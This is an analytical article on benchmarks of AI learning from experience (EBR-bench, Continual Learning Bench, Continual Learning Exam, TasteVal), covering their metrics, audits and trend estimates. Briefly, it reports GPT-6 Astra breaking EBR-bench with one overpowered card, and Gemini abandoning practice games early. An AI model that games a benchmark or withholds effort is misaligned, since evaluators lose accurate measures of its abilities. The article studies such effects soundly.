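EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of learning, avoids two problems that make EdgeBench's gains hard to interpret. An agent plays the same board game repeatedly, starting over each time, so it can carry over what it has learned but not half-finished work. Play is limited by number of games instead of hours, so a faster server gives no advantage. EBR-bench's weak points are small samples and rules that have changed several times since July 2026.

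### The game and a standard run

Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first, with no obvious obstacle to improving. Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues missions, is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it during training. Nearly everything happens through text on cards, so weak image recognition is unlikely to explain a low score. The game also requires both long-range planning and good play from turn to turn. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

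The player starts each playthrough by building a deck of 24 cards, which also works as a clock and a health bar. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. A good player spends some effort each round neutralizing threats, because that leaves more rounds for objectives. The score is the number of objectives completed out of 21, which are a mix of missions, rewards and notable events.

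In the current version, a run consists of ten playthroughs. Epoch AI tells the agent in the prompt that only the last two count and that it can use the first eight to explore. Epoch AI scores the run by the better of the last two, and repeats the run five times (ten times for older models). The agent can consult the rulebook, look up cards and study the map, but it has to discover which events count as objectives.

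Models compact their context several times within a single playthrough, so by its tenth game an agent no longer has the full record of its first. It can retain specific information across compactions only by saving it in a folder of notes.

### Flat scores in July

In the first version, agents played either 10 or 30 games and tried to score as high as possible over the last fifth of them. Epoch AI published curves over 30 games for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All three stayed roughly flat, far below the human baseline of 20 objectives, which one experienced player reported completing in a single recent playthrough. Epoch AI guessed that a new player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on the first try, mostly toward the lower end, and that the models did better than many beginners would.

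GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which had come out less than a year earlier. But the newer models were ahead from the start and improved no more with practice than the older ones. Even their advantage was uncertain, because each model had only one to three runs. Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5.

The agents' main tactical mistake was to chase objectives while the threats around them drained the deck. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, which leaves about 15 rounds in a day. Random play takes 3.5 and leaves 5.3 rounds, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left 7.7. These numbers fit a simple formula,

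$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1+f},$$

where $f$ is the fatigue per round and the 1 is presumably a card that leaves the deck each round anyway. Bringing $f$ down from 2.1 to 1.4 would give an agent ten rounds a day, more than two extra. The agents didn't improve in this way, even with 30 games to do it in.

The agents also tried few decks. Each deck combines one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Depending on the model, agents used their most-used type in between half and all of their practice games. Newer models, if anything, tried fewer decks, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8.

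An agent could fail to improve because it can't work out the lessons or because it can't apply them. Epoch AI tested what happened when agents were given the lessons, in a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Agents with the guide completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than agents that had played ten games and relied on their own notes. Epoch AI called this gain modest, considering that the guide was essentially an answer key.

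In a note added after publication, Epoch AI reports that it replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and gives explicit steps, and that the new guide raised scores by more than the first. Part of the first guide's small effect therefore came from its lack of detail rather than from the agents' inability to use advice.

Epoch AI concluded that AI systems are still fairly limited by what they have trained on, and that developers could probably raise scores on such games if they prioritized it. This limit might also explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved so much more on EdgeBench, where most tasks are of a more familiar, technical kind.

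### Comparing practice with no practice

Learning curves can overstate or understate learning here. Agents know that the practice games don't count, so their scores in those games partly reflect how hard they are trying. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided to move on to the scored games early and ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could. A jump in its score at game 25 would have looked like learning, even if it came only from trying harder. An agent that tries an odd deck in its eighth game may score badly but still learn something useful.

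The ablated learning score, which Epoch AI introduced on 27 July, avoids this by leaving the practice scores out. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what difference it makes, and the component here is practice. The calculation has three steps:

1. Let the agent play ten games, eight of them for practice, and take the better of the last two scores.
2. Start the same model afresh with only two games, tell it to score as high as possible immediately, and take the better of the two.
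3. Repeat both kinds of run, average each, and subtract the second average from the first.

If the long runs averaged 9 objectives and the short ones 6.5, the gain from practice would be 2.5 objectives. In both conditions, the agent is trying to score in the games that count. Both results are the better of two games, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes the advantage of picking the luckier game. It also mostly removes the effect of what the model already knew or could read in the rulebook.

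This measure probably understates learning somewhat, because an agent in a short run can use what it learned in its first game to do better in its second. It also doesn't separate learning better tactics from finding out which events count as objectives, since both raise the score.

### The audit

Generality Labs, an independent benchmark auditor hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench on 31 July. The auditors found it extremely well constructed as a game benchmark, apart from a bug in the game engine that Epoch AI fixed in August. They had more serious doubts about it as a test of learning. They concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but is weakened by "under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up fails to bring out what the models can do.

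The auditors reasoned that an agent can learn here only through its notes and compaction summaries, and suggested switching these off to see how much they contribute. Epoch AI agreed that learning depends on them but judged that a model could hardly play without them, since a single game needs several compactions. It regards the ablated learning score, introduced four days before the review, as an approximation of this test, because an agent makes far fewer notes and summaries in two games than in ten.

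The auditors also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They proposed that Epoch AI make agents reorganize their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction, and schedule compactions between games. Epoch AI declined all three proposals because it considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It found the case for using the same compaction method for every model compelling, but still let models use their developers' methods, since people would use those in practice.

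Epoch AI started runs of 18 games but dropped them in September because the extra games made little difference. Those results came from earlier models, however, and a model that learns more from eight practice games might also benefit from sixteen.

Epoch AI's position makes sense for measuring how well a model would learn on the job with ordinary software. But a learning score of zero then doesn't show whether the model is unable to learn or just keeps bad notes. Epoch AI acknowledges that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

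The compaction threshold shows how much the set-up can matter. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the context window. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were newer than those in the July report.

| Model | Effect of compacting at 250,000 tokens | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
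| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

When the harness summarized the model's history earlier, GPT-5.5 did much better and Fable 5 did much worse. Both changes were about as large as the gains from practice that Epoch AI later reported for most frontier models.

### Gains from practice by October

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative, meaning that some did worse after practice. According to Epoch AI, by October Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three. The five-objective gain is substantial and larger than what the July models got from the first strategy guide, though Epoch AI had changed the scoring in between.

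Epoch AI says that more capable models have taken better notes over time and gained more from practice. ARC Prize saw something similar when it had GPT-6 Astra explore unfamiliar game environments. Astra chose which notes to carry forward and used them to track objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented. Other models did this too, but Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density. This observation covers only one model's notes, but it makes Epoch AI's explanation more plausible.

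The size of the gains is hard to judge, because Epoch AI gives no intervals for them. Suppose, as an illustration, that results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 objectives. With five runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15} \approx 1.26,$$

and the 95% interval extends about 2.9 objectives to each side. A gain of five would be clearly above zero, but a single gain of two or three might not be. With ten runs in each condition, the interval would shrink to about 1.9 on each side. Several models gaining two or three objectives is better evidence than any one of them, since luck would push some scores below zero as well.

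The figure for Opus 5.5 also comes from a single setting, which Epoch AI doesn't name. Since September, Epoch AI has planned to test each new model in three settings: alone, alone with a particularly powerful card allowed, and with helper agents. If a model's true gain were the same in all three, the largest measured gain would be about one objective too high on average, given the same noise. The setting also affects how to interpret the gain, because with the powerful card allowed, much of it could come from discovering one trick.

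With helpers, up to four agents can play practice games at the same time, and a head agent decides whether to play itself or delegate. Epoch AI added helpers because agents kept repeating the same strategies, and it hoped that helpers would explore more widely. A large gain in this setting would reflect both the model and how it organizes its helpers, so it would be hard to compare with the July scores of models that played alone.

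Outside researchers can't easily check these possibilities. In September, Epoch AI stopped publishing charts of its learning experiments and now analyzes them internally.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the benchmark's researchers. The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had discovered how fully they could exploit it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this a creative way to break the benchmark.

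Epoch AI accepts that the strategy is legitimate, and its best human player also used it. It still banned the card on 22 September because it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find one trick. The ban removes the card from both play and the reference materials.

The ban prevents agents from discovering by experiment that the card is far stronger than it looks, which would be a good example of learning from interaction. But Astra's perfect score doesn't show that it discovered this by experiment. Agents can look up cards before they play, so Astra might have seen the card's potential from its text. In that case, it would do just as well in a two-game run, and its learning score would be close to zero. Also, once a model completes all 21 objectives without practice, practice can't raise its score, so the benchmark can no longer measure its learning.

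Epoch AI tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so it left most older results in place. It replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with results from runs without the card, and Astra's published score also comes from such a run. The older scores are probably still comparable, though a test with few runs could miss a difference of one or two objectives.

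### Thirteen human players

Epoch AI recruited 15 people between 15 July and 15 August to get a better human baseline than one person's recollection. They came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and their experience with games, and with Earthborne Rangers in particular, varied. Epoch AI excluded two who dropped out early, leaving 13.

The participants played through a text-based website built on the same game engine, with nearly the same information as the agents, and Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for completing at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15. Epoch AI described a score of 10 as "better than AI", which suggests that models were scoring below 10 at the time. As with the agents, the last two of ten playthroughs counted. People could also stop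 early if they announced beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count.

The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average outscored the median participant and occasionally matched the best one. Epoch AI has since removed the detailed human results from the benchmark's page and kept only the average and top scores as reference lines.

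These 13 people probably played better than a random sample would have, because some already knew the game and the two who left may have been struggling. This makes beating their median more impressive for a model, but the comparison only covers final scores, so it doesn't show that models learn as fast as people.

Epoch AI measures a person's learning by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two, and calls the result a within-run learning score. It can't calculate an ablated learning score for people, because someone who has played ten games can't become a beginner again and play only two.

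This method may exaggerate human learning. Suppose someone could have scored 4 or 6 in the opening games, depending on effort, and scored 14 at the end. If they didn't try hard at first, the measured gain would be 10 rather than the true 8. Epoch AI reviewed records of the human games and found nobody who failed to take the early ones seriously. It also expects early scores to be low regardless of effort, because the game is difficult to learn. The exaggeration is therefore probably small, but equal gains in objectives still don't mean quite the same thing for humans and AIs.

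Epoch AI could also calculate within-run scores for the agents, to compare them with people using the same formula. But agents don't always try as earnestly in practice as the people did, as when Gemini abandoned practice games, so the formula might inflate the agents' scores more than the people's.

### Why these results have no doubling time

Learning scores rose from around zero in July to between two and five in October, which suggests that newer models learn more from practice. We can't calculate a growth rate from these scores, mainly because a doubling time depends on the ratio between two gains, and the July gain is close to zero.

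Suppose one model gained one objective from practice, and a model released four months later gained five. That would be a fivefold increase, or a doubling every 1.7 months. If the older model's true gain was 0.2 objectives, the increase would be 25-fold and the doubling time 26 days. If its true gain was zero, there would be no doubling time to calculate. With five or ten runs per condition, Epoch AI couldn't distinguish between gains of 0, 0.2 and 1.

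The set-up also changed between the early and later scores. When Epoch AI introduced the ablated learning score in July, it also moved the compaction threshold from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of the context window. In August it found that GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 objectives better at the old threshold, and it has since gone back to 250,000 for every model outside the Claude Fable series. GPT-5.5's early learning score may therefore have been low partly because of the new threshold, but only if that threshold hurt long runs more than short ones, since an equal effect on both would cancel out.

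The prompt used for results after 21 August also makes it clearer that agents have to discover the 21 objectives themselves. This could lead an agent to explore more during practice, which would raise its learning score without any change in the model.

There are also too few individual scores to fit a line. Epoch AI gives a specific learning score only for Opus 5.5, and a range of two to three for the other models. As on EdgeBench, the maximum score also limits how much a model can improve. A model that completes 10 objectives without practice can gain at most 11 more with it.

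A straight-line trend, measured in extra objectives gained per year, could include models that learn nothing or get worse. To fit one, Epoch AI would need to run older models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 under the current rules, with the card banned and the same prompt, in both ten-game and two-game runs.

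## Continual learning benchmarks: carrying lessons from one task to the next

An agent that spends two hours improving a delivery-routing program, as on EdgeBench, may learn nothing that helps with the next program. Shivam explains in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that an agent that changes its approach after a failed attempt is using experience within one task, but doesn't necessarily keep anything useful for later tasks. Earthborne Rangers falls between learning within one task and learning across tasks, because the agent starts over each time but plays the same game. Two other benchmarks from 2026, Continual Learning Bench (June) and Continual Learning Exam (October), come closer to testing whether lessons transfer because they give agents a series of different problems.

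### Six sequences of related problems

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench from 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training and has to discover as it works through them.

| Domain | Problems | What the agent does | What earlier problems can teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Report which channels are in use | Which transmitters exist but are silent now |
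| Software | 19 | Fix bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimate survival for 36 patient groups from biased studies | How the studies' variables relate |
| Databases | 40 | Answer questions about an undocumented database | How it names tables and stores values |
| Poker | 120 | Play against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weakness |
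| Sales | 12 | Forecast demand at three furniture stores | How fast sales of each product type grow |

In the database sequence, for instance, one product group stores prices in cents and the others in dollars. An agent that remembers such details can answer a later question with one query instead of two or three. After question 20, a simulated migration changes the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

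A benchmark with nearly the same name, described on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, instead tests whether a model can use new material in the prompt.

### How the gain metric works

An agent's gain is its reward when it keeps its experience minus its reward when the researchers wipe its memory before every problem. In the database sequence, a correct answer earns $1-q/15$ points, where $q$ is the number of exploratory queries, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 0.551 points per question with experience and 0.205 without, a gain of 0.346.

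To average such gains over six different scoring systems, Asawa and colleagues divide each by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.551-0.205}{1-0.205} = 0.436.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in each condition and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible. Experience raised this agent's average reward by 44% of the gap between its average without experience and the maximum. Learning affects this baseline less than the one in Epoch AI's ablated learning score, where the agent without practice still plays two games and can learn from the first.

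Subtracting the starting score removes the advantage of a model that was better at the start, but dividing by the remaining room for improvement restores some of it. If one model rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and another from 0.5 to 0.6, both gain 0.1. Their normalized gains are 14% and 20%, so the model that started higher appears to learn more. Dividing this way is defensible if improvement gets harder as scores rise.

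### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave the full history in the model's context. The alternatives in the table are notes that the model rewrites as it goes, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with automatic compaction, and two dedicated memory systems. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook and revises it after each problem. The figures are normalized gains, averaged over the six sequences.

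| | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% | – | – | 9.4% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – | – | – |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – | – | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, but it is safer to conclude only that none of the systems they tested clearly beats it. ACE is the strongest evidence for their view, since with the same model it cost more than three times as much as plain context and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched plain context at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes. By late November, Asawa and colleagues had revised the gains on the leaderboard, and Mem0 was ahead of plain context with GPT-5.4, 22.4% to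 18.9%. The gain for GPT-5.4 with notes had doubled to 15.6%. Memory systems may have a clearer advantage with longer histories, because a full record of months of work wouldn't fit in a context window.

The differences are also uncertain. Their 95% intervals extend 2.5 to 9.1 points to each side. These intervals are too narrow because they leave out the noise in the memory-wiped condition, which the researchers ran only once per sequence.

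Nearly half of Sonnet 4.6's average gain with its full history comes from one sequence, sales. The published totals give normalized gains of 71% on sales, 25% on databases, 24% on radio monitoring, 23% on software, 7% on epidemiology and 3% on poker. Without sales, the average falls from 25% to 16%. In the sales sequence, the agent keeps its workspace, including its code, any forecasting models it has fitted, and sales records that a fresh agent never sees. Some of the gain therefore comes from reusing saved work, as in EdgeBench's continuous runs.

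Gains are smallest in the poker and epidemiology sequences, where remembering facts helps least. An agent can learn from earlier poker hands only by inferring a strategy from the opponent's bets. In epidemiology, it has to combine studies that use different variables and have different biases. Expert reviewers judged that an agent could learn the pattern behind the studies, but no system learned it.

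### When experience misleads

Experience sometimes made agents worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 1.0 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) when it kept its notes, but 2.6 when its memory was wiped. An expert who knew each opponent's strategy would have won about 9.5.

Agents often overreacted to the latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

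Agents also failed to use information from earlier studies. One epidemiology study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as irrelevant and gave all 28 the study's overall survival rate. It scored 0.005, compared with a best possible average of 0.162.

In an interview with Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Asawa says that models in the database sequence struggled to accept that their picture of the database might be out of date, even after an explicit notice of the migration (*Benchtalks #3*, 2026). The forecasting agent had the opposite problem and revised its beliefs too easily, so an instruction to trust past experience more, or less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

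Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after a change, such as a new poker opponent, from the gain on the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first problems. That part of the gain would be small even for an agent that transferred lessons well, because the calculation weights each part by its share of the problems, and only five of the 120 poker hands (counting the opening hand) come first after a change. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 failed to transfer lessons.

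### Five-level ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* uses assignments closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor, and the agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes as patches, prepares a security review, and writes a notice to customers about known faults. Later assignments reuse the list of fixes and the tests from earlier ones.

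An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. It passes a level only if its work satisfies every item on a hidden checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. The harness can keep notes and skills across all 120 tasks.

A second AI agent grades the work, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. One wrong "no" fails the whole level, so even a low error rate can fail correct work. If errors were independent and equally common on correct and incorrect items, a flawless submission with the average 27 items would pass only about 42% of the time. Wrongly passing an item matters less, because a submission with several faults passes only if the grader misses all of them. The completion rates may therefore be too low.

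The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of 11 models and four harnesses. Each combination took the whole exam twice. The first time, it could submit once per level and got no diagnostic feedback. The second time, if its first submission failed, it was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise and resubmit once.

The second run was better for 16 of the 17 configurations, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from completing 42.2% of levels to 47.7%, and it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%, and used more than twice as many tokens in the second run.

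### Why the feedback gain isn't a transfer gain

The 5.3 points measure how much it helps to revise a piece of work after criticism. An agent told that its spreadsheet failed on formatting can fix the formatting and pass without remembering anything for the next assignment. A second submission might also pass without any feedback, because the agent has more time to find its own mistakes or its second try happens to be better. An extra run with two submissions and no feedback would show how much the criticism adds.

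The ladder magnifies the effect of a successful revision. An agent that passes level 2 on its second try gets a chance at levels 3 to 5, which it would otherwise have failed automatically. Some of the gain at the later levels therefore comes just from getting to attempt them.

The chance of passing the next level was also higher later in a task. With one submission, the median configuration passed level 2 in 50% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 in 75% of the tasks where it had passed level 4. The agents may have been learning as they progressed, but the tasks in which an agent reaches level 4 are also the ones it was good at from the start, so these rates don't show whether learning caused the increase.

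*Continual Learning Exam* notes that an experiment with memory switched off would measure the knowledge an agent carries from one task to another, but the CLE Team didn't run one. The harness would return to its initial state before each task, while the model, feedback and budgets stayed the same.

The benchmark also allows a clearer test within a ladder, because researchers can start an agent at any level and supply the files it would need from the earlier ones. They could compare an agent that had worked through levels 1 to 3 with a fresh agent given the same files at level 4. Both would have the same saved work, so any advantage of the first agent would have to come from what it had learned. The published experiments all start at level 1, so they don't include this comparison.

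### Gains beside release dates

Neither benchmark shows whether newer models learn more from experience. On Continual Learning Bench, the fairest comparison is between the five models that kept their full history, because they share a set-up. The release months are those cited by Asawa and colleagues.

| Model | Release | Normalized gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 16.4% (± 3.8) |
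| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 25.4% (± 3.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 20.1% (± 9.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 6.2% (± 3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 19.5% (± 4.1) |

The newest model gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the older and smaller Gemini 3 Flash. A straight line fitted to the five models' gains falls by 0.3 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.9 to a rise of 8.3. If gains had doubled every three months from Gemini 3 Flash's level, they would have risen by about 6 points a month and reached 41% by April. No model came close to 41%, but five models in four months are too few to rule out even a rise that fast.

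*Continual Learning Exam* tests more models but doesn't run them all in the same harnesses, which makes them harder to compare. The Claude models ran only in Claude Code and the GPT models only in Codex, while the other six ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With two submissions, those six completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, a difference more than twice the median gain from feedback. A newer harness isn't always better. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that agents can get worse at tasks they had already solved when their harness gains more tools, skills and helper agents.

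The CLE Team did compare three successive versions of one model in the same harness, Hermes-Agent:

| Model | One submission | Two, with feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.0% | 23.5% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.2% | 30.7% | 9.5 points |

The gain from feedback rose with each version, even though the newest completed fewer levels than its predecessor. This is the best sign of progress in either benchmark, but only in revising work. Each result also comes from a single run, and chance can move these results by at least about a point. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion in OpenClaw was 1.3 points lower with a second submission and feedback than without them.

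There are hints that a newer model uses memory better. Asawa told Snorkel AI in June that Claude Fable had outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet when Anthropic ran it on Continual Learning Bench. He gave no figures and didn't say whether Fable had a larger gain or only a higher reward, which a smarter model could get without learning more. *Claude Fable 5*, a monkfrom.earth blog post about Anthropic's announcement, reports that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

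Even if that ratio is right, it can't be turned into a growth rate. Anthropic released the two models less than two weeks apart, so treating the threefold difference as growth would imply a doubling time of about eight days. The ratio reflects a difference between two model lines sold at the same time. In late November, the leaderboard kept by Asawa and colleagues still listed only the five models it launched with, none newer than April.

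## TasteVal: learning from experiments, with two measures and two growth rates

Unlike the two continual learning benchmarks, TasteVal has tested enough comparable models to give a growth rate. Jaffe and Sherburn asked 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 to design machine-learning experiments and act on the results. By one measure, the best models' ability has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, which matches EdgeBench's figure. By another measure from the same runs, it has doubled only every 14.6 months.

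"Research taste" is the judgment used in choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal sets the problem in advance and measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results.

### Eight problems and a fixed programmer

The eight tasks are small versions of the work of building a language model, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't train on them, but they give an example in which the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. Mandarin has 1.47 billion tokens in the pool and Zulu has 12 million, so the researcher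 must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how much spam to filter out of the rest.

The model under test acts as the researcher but can't write or run experiment code. It describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, writes the program, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. Before that, a third model checks each description and sends it back if it is too vague to carry out. Because the same agent always writes the code, a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

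A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor or when 120 hours have elapsed, whichever comes first. The researcher sees a validation score after each experiment that produces a scorable result, but never sees scores from the separate test set used for the final result. Each model had six runs per task. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who directed the same coding agent under the same budgets. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline.

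### Progress per hour of experiment

This set-up comes close to measuring learning speed, because the weights don't change and the model spends its budget on experiments it can learn from. It also avoids some of EdgeBench's problems. The 40-hour budget runs down only while the processor is working, so a model on slow servers loses little, and only 1.3% of model runs reached the 120-hour limit. All but the oldest models worked in the same simple harness, with a context window of at most 200,000 tokens.

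Extra attempts don't seem to explain the newer models' success either. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, while GPT-5 proposed about 44. These counts aren't fully comparable because at least one recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, often packed several training runs into one experiment.

Newer models also keep improving for longer. In 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, the selected solution's test score still rose after the 30th hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often got stuck near their first solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

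But TasteVal, like EdgeBench, also rewards prior knowledge. A researcher who already knows the best way to filter web pages learns nothing during the task, yet looks far more efficient than one who discovers it in the tenth experiment. EdgeBench subtracts a first-attempt score, and Epoch AI compares each model with an unpractised copy of itself, but TasteVal does neither.

Prior knowledge probably matters a lot here. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the submitted solutions by novelty. None contained a component new to the literature. Among runs at least half as efficient as the experts, most solutions combined published methods without changing them. So did 72% of the experts' solutions, and none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either.

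A side experiment tested whether models could predict results, since a researcher who can foresee a failure can avoid spending hours on it. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and estimated each one's score. They have now closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score will be the same as last time) and the limit set by random variation. They could see earlier results from each run, so their predictions draw on both prior knowledge and learning, which the experiment doesn't separate.

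### Hours needed and score reached

The compute multiplier compares how long the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Let $s^*$ be the highest score that both reached, and $h(s^*)$ the hours of processor time each one used to get there. Then

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{h_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{h_{\text{model}}(s^*)}.$$

The multiplier is 2 if the model needed half as many hours as the expert, and 0.1 if the model needed all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had passed after four. The multiplier for o1 is 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of o1's budget to match its final score.

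A single reference works only for models of roughly similar strength. If a model never reaches the expert's first score, the formula gives it the same result as a model that is weaker still. If a model passes the expert's best score early, nothing it achieves afterwards counts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result using models that can be compared with two references.

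Suppose one such model has a multiplier of 0.5 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5. Opus 5 is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model that is 1.8 times as efficient as Opus 5 has a multiplier of 1.8 × 1.25 = 2.25 against the experts. The conversion is rough because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate this ratio separately for each task, averaging over several linking models.

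The performance multiplier depends only on the final test score, not on how long the work took. It is scaled so that a naive baseline gets 0 and the expert's result gets 1. For example, if the error is 4.0 for the naive solution, 3.0 for the expert and 3.2 for the model, then the model has achieved 80% of the expert's improvement and its performance multiplier is 0.8.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
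|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 (0.55–1.13) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. As with METR's time horizons, the trend is more certain than any single value.

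Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54). Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier follows a single line over the whole period, doubling every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8).

### Why one set of runs gives two rates

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 63% because scores flatten out as a run goes on. The same flattening occurs on EdgeBench, where GPT-5.5's small lead in points over GPT-5.4 corresponded to hours of work.

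Imagine an expert whose score rises like this:

| Hours of processor time | 1.25 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A model that makes the same progress at a quarter of the expert's speed scores 0.70 after 40 hours, which the expert reached after 10. Its compute multiplier is 0.25 and its performance multiplier is 0.70. A model that works at twice the expert's speed scores 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.10 after 40, so its multipliers are 2 and 1.10. The curve is invented, but these pairs of multipliers are close to those measured for GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. The second imagined model is eight times as fast as the first, and its final score is 57% higher.

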